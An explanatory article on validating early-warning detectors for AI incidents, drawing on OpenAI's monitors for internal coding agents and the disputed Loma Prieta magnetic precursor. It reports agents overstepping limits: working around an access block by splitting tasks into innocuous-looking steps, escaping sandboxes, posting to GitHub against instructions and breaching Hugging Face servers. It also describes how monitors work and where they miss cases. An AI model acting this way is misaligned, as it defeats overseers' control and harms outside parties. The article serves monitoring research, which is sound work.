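# How to validate early-warning anomaly detectors for AI incidents and rule out artefacts

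## How early-warning detectors for AI incidents work and why they raise false alarms

An early-warning detector for AI incidents reads the records of a deployed AI system and raises an alarm when something in them suggests that harm may follow. An AI incident occurs when a deployed AI system causes harm or takes a seriously unauthorised action, such as wiping a database or breaking into another company's servers. Detectors are needed more now that AI systems have become agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software with little supervision. People cannot read every step of that work, so operators use automatic monitors to pick out the sessions that need attention.

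Early-warning detectors can work only if incidents have precursors, which are measurable changes that occur before an incident and are connected with it. The connection matters because a search through the hours before almost any incident will turn up something odd, and much of it would have been there even if no incident had followed. Validating a detector means finding out whether its alarms come from precursors or from something else. The best-documented false precursors come from geophysics and medicine, and their lessons apply to AI only by analogy. The evidence from AI systems is newer, and much of it consists of developers' accounts of their own monitors.

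### One agent session, from record to alarm

A detector includes every stage from recording data to raising an alarm, and a fault at any stage can produce a warning. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a coding agent inside OpenAI that ran into an "Access is denied" error. The agent tried several ways around the restriction, at one point splitting the work into steps so small that none looked obviously problematic alone, and eventually switched to an approach that followed the rules.

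Detection starts with telemetry, the records that a detector reads. For a coding agent, these can include the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the agent's replies, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought"), and every command it issued with its result. Some detectors also read internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output, or logs from outside the conversation, such as network traffic. If the logging software drops a record, later steps cannot recover it.

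Software then reduces the records to features, quantities that might bear on risk, and combines the features into a score. A very simple feature would be the number of times the agent tried again after a refusal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the session contained eight such retries. Nobody can tell whether eight is high without knowing what other sessions look like, and for that the detector needs a baseline, the level and spread of the score that its operators treat as normal. If earlier sessions averaged 2 retries with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised score is

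z = (8 − 2) / 1.5 = 4,

or four standard deviations above normal. With the threshold at 4, the session sets off an alarm. (Retry counts do not follow a bell curve, so a real system would more likely place the threshold at some percentile of past scores, or wherever the reviewers can cope with the number of alarms. The logic is the same.)

In a true early-warning system, an alarm opens a warning window of stated length, say 24 hours. If the predicted incident does not begin within the window, the alarm was false. If it does, the lead time is the time between the alarm and the start of the incident.

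Last, the alarm has to reach somebody. According to IT Brief UK, the system that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 automatically reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts the teams that investigate. A review at that point cannot stop anything the agent did during the session. It gives early warning only of later harm, such as harm from a program that the agent left behind and that has yet to run. Faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an action takes place.

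### Anomaly detectors, classifiers and judge models

The retry counter is an anomaly detector. It has a record of what is normal and flags departures from it, without using any description of misconduct. It might therefore catch a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, but it also flags innocent sessions that are unusual.

Most of the monitors that AI developers have described instead look for behaviour specified in advance. A classifier learns to recognise the behaviour from examples. The activation probes described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* are lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. A judge model is a language model that reads an AI system's records and scores them for suspicious behaviour, usually following written instructions.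 OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that one language model could read another's chain of thought and flag reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in how a task awards success.

The two families overlap. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to find misbehaviour that nobody had named in advance, by examining how users responded to the AI's actions.

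Judge models and numerical detectors pose similar validation problems. A judge model has no explicit mean or standard deviation, but people chose its instructions and severity levels with particular sessions in mind, and a change in traffic can make those choices unsuitable, just as it can with a numerical baseline. People also count the judge's flags and draw conclusions from the totals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to spot emerging behaviours. A rise in flags is then an anomaly signal, and it could come from the model, the tasks or the monitor.

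The choice of monitor affects how many cases are caught in practice. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of an update that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, covers a comparison of judge models. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on the related models Terra and Luna, and OpenAI conceded that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. An operator who switched judges would therefore see the number of alarms change even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

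### Four causes of an alarm

The session with eight retries could have come about in four ways.

The session could contain a real precursor to an incident. In that case, the agent is retrying to test the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it, and an hour later it gets out. The retries and the escape are part of the same course of action, so a reviewer who halted the session before the escape would have prevented the incident.

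The alert could reflect unusual but harmless activity. For example, a security engineer might ask the agent to list the folders it cannot open, and trying them produces eight refusals. The detector counts the refusals correctly, but no incident follows.

The baseline could have changed. Suppose the operator has switched to a more persistent model, which averages eight retries where the old one averaged two. Measured against the old baseline, a typical session now scores 4 and sets off the alarm. This is baseline drift, a gradual or sudden change in the normal level or spread of a score. New users, new tasks or a reworded instruction can also cause it. OpenAI's "Access is denied" case is a small example. The company concluded that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged the agent's behaviour. After it revised the prompt, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop,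 IT Brief UK reported.

The alarm could also be an artefact, a signal that comes from the measuring system rather than the agent. For example, the agent may have made four retries, which would score 1.3, but the log shows eight because a software update made the system record each one twice.

These sessions all score 4, so moving the threshold cannot separate them. Telling them apart requires information from outside the score, such as what the user asked for, when the model changed, and whether a second log matches the first.

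The causes can also overlap, most dangerously when a changed baseline is also a real precursor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) compares an internal model trained for very long tasks with its predecessors. When the sandbox blocked the earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user, but the new one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it got past its sandbox and opened a public request on GitHub, although its instructions were to post results only to Slack. Persistence was normal behaviour for the new model, and it also led to the incident. An operator who saw blocked attempts rise after the switch and reset the baseline to match would have lost the warning.

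Real warning signs are harder to identify when incidents are rare. A company with three serious incidents in a year has only three stretches of pre-incident records to learn from, and with enough features to choose among, some feature will look unusual in all three by chance. Even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms, because ordinary periods far outnumber those that precede incidents. Waiting for more cases is not enough. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that changing users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. A longer record therefore contains more incidents, but its early and late parts are less alike.

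When a reviewer halts a session after an alarm, nobody learns whether an incident would have followed, so the alarm cannot be scored as a hit or a false alarm without an additional assumption. OpenAI makes the related point that safeguards which block actions limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them.

### OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents

The most fully described detector in live use monitors the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. These agents are a sensitive case because they can access some company systems and inspect the documentation and code behind the safeguards. The monitor disclosed in March 2026 is a judge model built with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It receives the full conversation history, including user, developer and assistant messages, chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. It flags behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent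 or with internal security and compliance rules, and people see only the flagged interactions.

IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months (a trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps in a session). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported internally, as well as others that might have escaped notice. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups, lay outside its coverage.

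A thousand alerts in tens of millions of trajectories is an alert rate of at most about one in ten thousand, which shows that human review of moderate cases is feasible. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require knowing how many of the thousand were red-team exercises, how many of the rest were confirmed on investigation as real misbehaviour, and how many of those had any connection with a later incident. IT Brief UK's account contains none of these numbers. It also gives no lead times, as expected, since the monitor is meant to find misconduct in finished sessions rather than forecast an event within a stated window.

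The match with employee reports is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because employees report only what they notice. Misbehaviour that is obvious to a user is likely to be easy for a judge model to detect too, and employees may well have missed any failure too subtle for the monitor. The account also omits the number of employee reports, and matching ten out of ten would be much weaker evidence than matching five hundred out of five hundred.

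OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates, the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag, on open-ended real traffic without more targeted control evaluations and red-teaming. In a separate test, where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the latest monitor had a perfect score, but OpenAI said the test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects. The absence of cases at the top severity level is therefore equally consistent with no serious scheming having occurred and with the monitor having missed it.

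### Later versions of the monitor

OpenAI has since extended the system several times and published more about its false alarms, but still not their rate. After the trouble with its long-running model, the company added a monitor that follows the trajectory in real time and can pause the session. If the monitor has raised a false alarm, the user can let the work continue. OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and staff judged all the misses to be of low severity. Because the replays contained no ordinary work, they cannot show how often the monitor interrupts a session unnecessarily. OpenAI said it was still tuning the system to reduce such interruptions.

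In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents running on a research model escaped their isolation and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active on those evaluations, so the incident provides no evidence about how accurate such monitors are.

The October update describes four layers of monitoring. Activation probes screen the traffic using little compute. A judge model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs the doubtful cases. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside telemetry before anyone receives an alert. Internal traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the training runs of the most advanced models go straight to the judge model.

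OpenAI also sends the judge model a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, which is useful for validation. If the judge found three bad sessions in that sample, a fair estimate would be that about sixty had got past the probes in total. This estimate assumes the judge is always right, so it leaves out bad sessions that both the probes and the judge miss.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, too late to warn of the escape, but more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The replay tested only one incident, which OpenAI already knew about when it strengthened the monitors. As NDTV Profit notes, it does not establish that the system would detect every similar incident in time. A live case from September is better evidence,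 though it is also a single case. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

False alarms still prevent OpenAI from paging responders around the clock for every workload, according to Diario TI. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Other alerts wait for working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic, which the March monitor was built for. OpenAI's update gives no numerical detection rates.

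A detector that begins to read more traffic will raise more alarms even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. METR, an AI safety research group, estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. This estimate has a different base from the March figure, so the two do not show a decline. By 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. Anyone comparing alarm counts from March and November would have to correct for the change in coverage before drawing conclusions about the agents.

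### Gaps in monitoring practice

OpenAI is unusual in how much it has disclosed, but the problems are common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the broadest survey of them. It draws on the views of more than 250 workshop participants and a review of 87 papers. The report describes what practitioners and researchers find missing, but does not measure how often monitors fail. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and the literature search closed that June, before the deployments described above.

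Several of the gaps concern the baseline. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted agreed deviation thresholds that would trigger a review. Rao and colleagues cite Dolin and colleagues, who describe detecting drift, or shifts in the data between the periods before and after deployment, as one of the initial challenges of monitoring. Participants raised two practical questions about drift. They asked how to notice that a model has become stale, and how the monitoring of drift is affected if monitoring leads quickly to intervention. The second question is difficult for any detector that works, because each correction it prompts also changes the traffic from which its next baseline will come.

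Ground truth, meaning reliable labels for what really happened, is also scarce. Dolin and colleagues found that labels from live use are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. Without them, a validator cannot count hits and false alarms. Logging is another weak point. Large systems scatter their records over many machines, and where many agents work at once, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all of them at the same instant. A detector that depends on the order of events across agents may therefore be using the wrong order.

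One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and one said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results was important but ignored in practice. Some did not know what their organisation planned to do after finding an anomaly.

Even the list of incidents for judging a detector is unsettled. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes "AI incident" as a relatively new term without a clear definition, and note that each incident database applies its own criteria. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers. Two validators using incidents from different databases could therefore run the same detector over the same records and get different false-alarm rates.

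## The Loma Prieta precursor that came from a faulty sensor

A disputed earthquake warning from California shows how to check a claimed precursor. It is a good model for AI cases because the sensor's stored output, its operating logbook and the records of distant instruments all survived, so critics could test the claim almost twenty years later.

A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Loma Prieta, a peak south of San Francisco Bay, on 17 October 1989. Fraser-Smith, Bernardi and colleagues (1990), in *Low-frequency magnetic field measurements near the epicenter*, reported that a sensor at Corralitos, 7 km from the epicentre, had recorded unusual magnetic noise in the five weeks before the earthquake. Thomas, Love and Johnston (2009), in *On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake*, concluded that the noise came from a malfunction in the sensor system.

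### One coil and nine frequency bands

Engineers at Stanford University had run the sensor since October 1987, but not to predict earthquakes. In the 2008 magazine feature *Cracking the Earthquake Code*, Kwok connects their work with research on submarine communication for the US Navy.

A changing magnetic field produces a voltage in a coil of wire. The sensor at Corralitos was a single coil aligned with magnetic east–west. A series of amplifiers enlarged its small voltages, and a computer sampled the result 30 times a second. The computer divided the samples into 136-second blocks and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. This gave the strength of the noise in nine bands between 0.01 and 10 hertz (cycles per second). The computer then averaged 13 or 14 blocks into one figure per band for each half hour.

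The system stored only those averages and discarded the raw samples because disk space was short, according to the Stanford team's chapter in the U.S. Geological Survey's *The Loma Prieta, California, earthquake of October 17, 1989* (1993). The equivalent for an AI detector would be keeping the features but not the telemetry they were computed from. Nobody can now check whether the signal's shape looks like a natural wave or an electrical fault. QuakeFinder acknowledges this limitation in its *Science Brief*, although the company runs its own magnetic sensors in the hope of finding precursors. It adds that there was no identical instrument nearby to verify the readings.

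All nine bands came from one analogue signal, so a fault in the coil or the amplifiers could disturb several of them at once. Agreement between the bands was therefore weak evidence that the noise was real.

### Five weeks of unusual noise

The unusual activity began around 12 September 1989, when bursts of noise started to alternate between two neighbouring bands that together covered 0.05 to 0.2 hertz. On 5 October these gave way to a rise in noise across almost the whole frequency range. The rise was greatest near 0.01 hertz, where the amplitude reached about 30 times its normal level before gradually declining. A day before the earthquake, noise between 0.2 and 5 hertz dipped. About three hours before the shock, noise at the lowest frequencies jumped. The largest readings were 10 to 30 times the already raised level and exceeded the instrument's range.

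The claim was persuasive largely because of the sensor's position and this last jump. The team had also looked for ordinary explanations. Small foreshocks were unlikely to have caused the readings by shaking the coil, because seismologists had recorded no significant shocks beforehand and earlier local earthquakes of about magnitude 5 had barely affected the half-hour averages. A magnetic storm was also an unlikely cause, because Kp, the global index of magnetic activity, stayed moderate until a storm on 20 October.

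There was a physical argument as well. A second Stanford system, 52 km from the epicentre, recorded higher frequencies and showed nothing unusual. The team could account for this with the skin depth, the distance over which a plane electromagnetic wave in a conducting material falls to 1/e (about 37%) of its strength:

δ = √(2 / ωμσ)

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of the ground and σ is its electrical conductivity. With a conductivity of 0.1 siemens per metre, δ is 15.9 km at 0.01 hertz and 1.59 km at 1 hertz. The earthquake started about 17.6 km down. From that depth, roughly a third of a 0.01-hertz signal would reach the surface, compared with about 16 millionths of a 1-hertz signal. A source deep in the fault would therefore appear strongest at the lowest frequencies, as the Corralitos noise did. This makes the claim plausible, although an electronic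 fault that mainly affected low frequencies could produce the same pattern.

Fraser-Smith and colleagues wrote only that the changes "may have been magnetic precursors". Malcolm Johnston, who edited the Geological Survey's 1993 volume, called them "the most intriguing observations" from before the earthquake. He also noted that nearby seismometers and more distant strain gauges had recorded no matching disturbance, which strongly limited the size of any underground source. In the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Detail Possible Precursors to Loma Prieta Earthquake*, he asked for confirmation from other sites and said that similar devices were already in place at Parkfield and two locations in southern California. By November 2008 the original paper and its 1991 follow-up had gathered more than 214 citations and had helped motivate new sensor networks and even satellite projects, though Johnston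 was by then one of the critics.

### Twenty-one months of data and a logbook

The original papers focused on September and October 1989. Thomas and colleagues examined the logbook and all the available data, from 1 January 1989 to 5 October 1990. The baseline at Corralitos had moved repeatedly over this longer period.

| Period | Noise at Corralitos | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March to 12 September 1989 | Offset, clearest in the high-frequency bands | Began after an eight-day data gap |
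| 12 September to 5 October 1989 | Bursts alternating between two bands | Part of the reported precursor |
| 5 to 18 October 1989 | Raised in all bands | Part of the reported precursor |
| About 20 October to 26 November 1989 | Raised in all bands | Began when power returned after the earthquake |
| 3 December 1989 to 24 May 1990 | Lower than before, clearest in the low-frequency bands | Began after a week-long data gap |
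| 6 June to 10 July 1990 | Rising in all bands to the highest level of the 21 months | Began after another data gap and ended with an amplifier change |

The last row is the most damaging to the claim. Noise in every band climbed for a month, then returned to levels typical of early 1989 after an amplifier change logged on 10 July 1990. Thomas and colleagues ask why the equally odd changes of March 1989 and June 1990 should not count as false precursors if the changes before the earthquake count as real ones.

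Together, the periods in the table cover about 70% of the archive, so an earthquake on a random date would probably have fallen inside one of them. The shifts differed in size and frequency, so a detector confined to 0.01 hertz would have found fewer, but nobody had set such a rule in advance, and the team recognised the pattern only after the earthquake.

The jump three hours before the shock is harder to dismiss. Thomas and colleagues found similar jumps on several other occasions, most notably around 25 March 1990. If the whole archive contained six, for illustration, the chance that one would begin within the three hours before a given moment would be about 18 hours in 15,400, or roughly 1 in 850, which is still a striking coincidence. But that figure would be valid only if someone had chosen the three-hour window beforehand. The chance of finding something striking was much higher, because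 there were nine bands to search and rises, dips and alternating bursts would all have counted, at any interval from hours to weeks before the shock.

### Simultaneous data from Kakioka and Fresno

The longer record shows that the baseline was unstable, but not whether the cause was the sensor or the Earth's magnetic field. To find out, Thomas and colleagues needed data from other instruments. The nearest magnetometers, about 3 km from the Corralitos sensor, had been out of operation since 1986. The observatory at Fresno, 201 km from the epicentre, had recorded only one value a minute, too few for the Corralitos bands, so they compared slightly lower frequencies there. Kakioka in Japan was 8,284 km away, but it had recorded the field every second, which was unusual in 1989. They could reconstruct the two lowest Corralitos bands from its data, including the one that had attracted most attention.

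Kakioka and Fresno had stable baselines over the 21 months, without the shifts seen at Corralitos. All three recorded the same large, worldwide magnetic storms in March and November 1989, even though the noise baseline at Corralitos had shifted by a factor of about nine. That would happen if the Corralitos sensor was responding to the ordinary magnetic field but amplifying it by the wrong amount.

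Thomas and colleagues tested this with the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 for perfectly opposite movement to +1 for perfect agreement. They first smoothed each series over two days to remove the daily cycle, and then calculated r in a running window of 10.7 days. The coefficient has a useful property here. For any positive constant a,

r(x, ay + b) = r(x, y).

A sensor that amplified every reading ninefold would therefore still correlate perfectly with a working one, as long as the amplification stayed constant. The correlation falls if the amplification changes partway through a window or if the sensor adds noise.

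Measurements from Kakioka and Fresno correlated closely almost throughout. Those from Corralitos generally correlated with both until about 26 September 1989, when the correlation began to fall towards zero. It recovered after the broad rise in noise began on 5 October and was high again before the earthquake. From then until July 1990 it was intermittent, and it improved for a while immediately after the amplifier change.

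The recovery in October is the best evidence against an underground source. During part of the supposed precursor, the noise at Corralitos rose and fell with the magnetic field in Japan, which a Californian fault could not have driven. Thomas and colleagues put the statistical confidence in this correlation above 99%. That figure warrants some caution because smoothing makes neighbouring values similar, leaving far fewer independent points than the 512 half-hour values in a full window.

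This comparison has two gaps. First, data from distant observatories cannot distinguish an electronic malfunction from local amplification by the rock. Merzer and Klemperer proposed in 1997 that stress made the crust near the fault more conductive, which might have enhanced natural magnetic noise there. The case against their explanation depends on the shifts at other times and the fall in noise after the repair. Second, the two-day smoothing blurs any event that lasts three hours, so the correlations have almost no bearing on the final jump.

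### The calibration signal that missed the fault

The Corralitos system checked its own sensor by continuously generating a constant-strength magnetic field at 12.5 hertz and storing the response as a separate index. The index was 15 when the sensor was nominally working and 0 when it was not, so a steady index seemed to show that the readings were sound.

The index showed no significant change during any of the baseline shifts in the table. It stayed normal even in June and July 1990, when the noise peaked, and rose only from about 15.2 to 15.5 after the servicing. Thomas and colleagues concluded that it could not reliably identify defective data, and found it understandable that people had trusted the sensor.

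They do not explain why the index missed the problem, but the design partly explains it. The test signal's frequency was above all nine measurement bands and more than a thousand times the frequency at which the claimed precursor was strongest. The signal could confirm that the equipment was running, but it did not test how the equipment handled 0.01 hertz. The initial calibration had a similar gap. Before installation, the engineers had used a real magnetic field to calibrate the bands above 0.1 hertz but had calculated the response of the lower bands from theory.

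The steady index is also hard for the critics to explain, because an amplifier that enlarged every frequency ninefold should have enlarged the test signal too. If an amplifier was at fault, it must have distorted low frequencies more than high ones, or failed in some more complicated way.

Fraser-Smith told Kwok that in the last hours before the earthquake the signals grew so large that the computer reported calibration errors, the first in two years of monitoring. He took the errors as a sign of how strong the signal was, but a failing amplifier might also have produced them.

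An AI monitor could give false assurance in a similar way. If an operator sends it the same blatant violation every hour and it raises an alarm each time, the operator knows the pipeline is running, but not whether the monitor still scores subtle misconduct as it did a month earlier.

### The case against the amplifier

The records show that the Corralitos baseline was unstable, that the other stations did not share its shifts, and that the worst episode ended when the amplifier was changed. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that an amplifier also caused the noise of September and October 1989. In their abstract, Thomas and colleagues call the anomaly an artefact of sensor malfunction, but in their discussion they more cautiously attribute "at least part" of it to a problem with amplification. The two bands swapped on a nearly exact 12-hour schedule, which they considered too regular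 to be natural but had no specific explanation for.

An earlier version of the critique, the conference abstract *The 1989 Ms 7.1 Loma Prieta, California, Magnetic Earthquake Precursor Revisited* (2007), attributed the key features to enlarged readings and wrong time stamps, possibly from digital processing or later handling of the data. The critics received the logbook on 18 December 2007, and their 2009 paper points to the amplifier instead. It was reasonable to revise the diagnosis when better records arrived, but the change means that the evidence for some fault is stronger than the evidence for any particular one.

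### The defence and later replies

Supporters of the precursor had seen the same archive and came to the opposite conclusion. Culp, Klemperer and colleagues (2007) presented the 21 months of data in *Re-affirming the Magnetic Precursor to the 1989 Loma Prieta, CA, Earthquake* at a geophysics conference, and they also gave the critics the data and the logbook. Scientists from the Geological Survey spoke on both sides at that meeting, according to Kwok. The geophysicist Alan Linde told her the argument that the data were corrupted left him "totally unpersuaded". He considered the measurements sound, but thought it much harder to say whether the earthquake had caused the signal.

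Campbell (2009), in *Natural magnetic disturbance fields, not precursors, preceding the Loma Prieta earthquake*, attributed the signal to natural magnetic disturbances rather than the earthquake. Fraser-Smith, McGill and Bernardi (2011), in *Comment on "Natural magnetic disturbance fields, not precursors"*, rejected his arguments as false but did not answer the claim that the sensor was faulty. Fraser-Smith, McPhee and colleagues (2013) replied directly to Thomas and colleagues in *Comments on "On the reported magnetic precursor"*, which a Stanford publication list gives as in review, without a volume or page number.

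Fraser-Smith called for further measurements, which could have settled the matter. In Eos (2008), the American Geophysical Union's newspaper, he cited four groups' reports of magnetic disturbances before four large earthquakes. His own instruments had detected nothing before the 1994 Northridge earthquake, which was smaller than magnitude 7, and he told Kwok that his sensor had been too far away. The magnitude 6 Parkfield earthquake of 2004 had many sensitive instruments nearby and also produced no magnetic warning. Fraser-Smith thought it was too small. These explanations may be correct, but they leave very few earthquakes that could count against the theory.

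Later reviews have been unfavourable. Masci and Thomas (2015), in *Are there new findings in the search for ULF magnetic precursors to earthquakes?*, examined two then-recent claims about ultra-low-frequency signals and found no significant evidence of precursors in either. QuakeFinder has since announced a study with Google Research that reports a statistically significant electromagnetic signal in the days before California earthquakes. If that result holds up, it would make magnetic precursors more credible in general, but it could not make the Corralitos record reliable.

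### Three checks for a claimed warning

The first check is to get a longer record. The noise looked exceptional in two months of Corralitos data but common in 21 months. Even the longer record was incomplete, because the sensor began recording in October 1987 and the available data started in January 1989. The equivalent check for an AI detector is to run it unchanged over all the retained telemetry, which requires the operator to have kept the original records as well as the scores.

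Outside data should come from a source that does not share the suspected fault. Kakioka was useful despite its distance because it had its own sensor and amplifiers, whereas the nine Corralitos bands all shared the same ones. OpenAI's comparison of transcripts with network logs applies the same idea to AI agents, provided a separate system collects the logs.

A maintenance log lets investigators match a change in the readings to work on the equipment. The Corralitos log omitted the data gap of May and June 1990, and Thomas and colleagues believe that an entry dated 1 July should read 11 July. But without its note of the amplifier change, the return to normal noise in July would have had no visible cause. A comparable log for an AI monitor would give the date of every change to the logging software, the judge model and its instructions.

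## Defining the warning and counting false alarms

The Stanford team recognised its pattern only after the earthquake, so there was no fixed definition of a warning with which to count false alarms. Someone validating an AI detector can avoid this by writing down what will count as an incident, and as a warning of one, before looking at the data. The document can be a page long, but it must cover seven things. The example entries below are invented and use the retry counter described earlier.

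| Entry | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Which events the detector should predict | An agent acts outside its sandbox without permission |
| Start time | Where the lead time ends | The first outside action in the network log |
| Signal | The quantity and its baseline | Retries after a refusal in one session, against the previous 30 days |
| Threshold | The score that raises an alarm | 4 standard deviations above the mean |
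| Warning window | How long an alarm stays open | 24 hours |
| Minimum lead time | The shortest notice that still lets someone act | 30 minutes |
| Unit | What counts as one alarm | An episode, meaning all alarms from one task within 24 hours |

The minimum lead time depends on how quickly people respond as well as on the software. OpenAI staff review some alerts only during working hours. If such an alert arrives at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody opens it until 09:00 on Monday, it gives no useful warning of an incident that happens within those 63 hours.

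### How later choices turn a miss into a hit

Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox at 14:00 on a Wednesday. The detector had raised an alarm at 07:00 on Tuesday. At 11:00 on Wednesday the score reached 3.7, and at 13:50 it passed 4 and raised a second alarm. Under the example specification the detector missed the incident. Tuesday's window had closed seven hours before the escape, 3.7 was below the threshold, and the last alarm gave only ten minutes' notice. (The specification should also say how to score that last alarm. It was not false, but it was too late, and a separate count of late alarms keeps it from inflating either total.)

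An analyst who set the rules afterwards could turn the miss into a hit through any of several changes that seem reasonable individually. A 36-hour window would make Tuesday's alarm a hit, and a threshold of 3.5 would do the same for the score at 11:00. Dropping the minimum lead time would let the 13:50 alarm count. The analyst could also date the incident from 15:00, when the agent first damaged something, so that the 13:50 alarm came 70 minutes before it.

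Whether an alert counts as early can depend on which event marks the start of the incident. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. The alert was therefore late if the incident began with the escape, but early if it began with the breach.

The unit of counting can change the result even more. Suppose the escaping agent had split its task among 60 sessions, and the detector raised a timely alarm for each, plus 20 unrelated false alarms that month. Counted by session, 60 of 80 alarms were correct, or 75%. Counted by episode, 1 of 21 was correct, or about 5%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will think the detector predicted many incidents.

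The signal and the incident are just as easy to adjust. If retries had stayed flat, the analyst could have tried session length or the number of files opened until one rose. The analyst could also turn a false alarm into a hit by widening the definition of "incident" to include an agent that deleted a temporary folder without asking. With only three plausible values for each of the seven entries, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 specifications. Many would give similar results, so the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is hard to calculate, but it is far higher than for a single specification fixed in advance.

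People can still explore old data to find candidate signals. But an incident that helped someone choose the rules cannot also serve as evidence that the rules work. The revised specification needs a new date and needs to be tested on incidents that its author has not yet examined.

### Start dates and discovery dates

Two incidents from 2026 show how easily an incident can be misdated. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but the company didn't learn of it until August, at least 44 days later. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

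If a validator uses a seven-day warning window and enters 20 July as the date of the Hugging Face incident, any alarm from 13 July onwards counts as a hit, although the attack was in its last day by then. An alarm on 10 July, which could have been a real warning, counts as false. The Medicare case is worse, because a window ending in August includes no days before 18 June. Alarms may also cluster around a discovery date because investigators search logs, rerun agents and change settings. A detector could then appear to predict incidents when it was only responding to investigations.

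Late discovery also contaminates the control windows, the periods without an incident used to measure how often a signal appears anyway. A validator choosing quiet periods in July would have had no reason to exclude 18 June. Validators can leave the most recent months out of the control data, for at least as long as the longest detection delay so far. They can also date each version of the incident list and score the detector again whenever someone adds or corrects an entry.

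Reporting forms are beginning to separate these dates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, reviews the main frameworks. It notes that the European Commission's template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but does not formally define them, so the "end" could be the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In the paper's own template, the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. When the start is estimated, a validator can score the detector twice, using the earliest and the latest plausible start times, and report both results.

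### Which events belong on the list

Sidhu and colleagues also list open questions, including when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The definitions in use also differ on near misses. The OECD and EU AI Act definitions require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's SB 53 covers one kind of event without harm, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises catastrophic risk.

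This disagreement affects the measured performance of any detector whose alarms lead reviewers to halt sessions. If only actual harm counts as an incident, an alarm that helped reviewers prevent harm counts as false, so the detector appears worse when reviewers respond well. Including confirmed near misses in the list of incidents avoids this, but someone must judge what would have happened if the session had continued, and that person should not see the detector's score while deciding.

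The source of the incident list also matters, because if every incident on it came from the detector's own alarms, recall is 100% no matter how many incidents the detector missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. An automated list can therefore leave out many incidents, though the proportion may be quite different for misconduct by agents, since these were problems in running a cloud service.

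### False alarms when precursors are rare

Once the unit is fixed, every unit falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a precursor that raised an alarm, and a false negative (FN) is one that did not. A false positive (FP) is a harmless unit that raised an alarm, and a true negative (TN) is one that did not. Four measures follow:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of precursors that the detector catches
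- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless units that raise an alarm
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct
- false alarms per day = false-positive rate × harmless units per day

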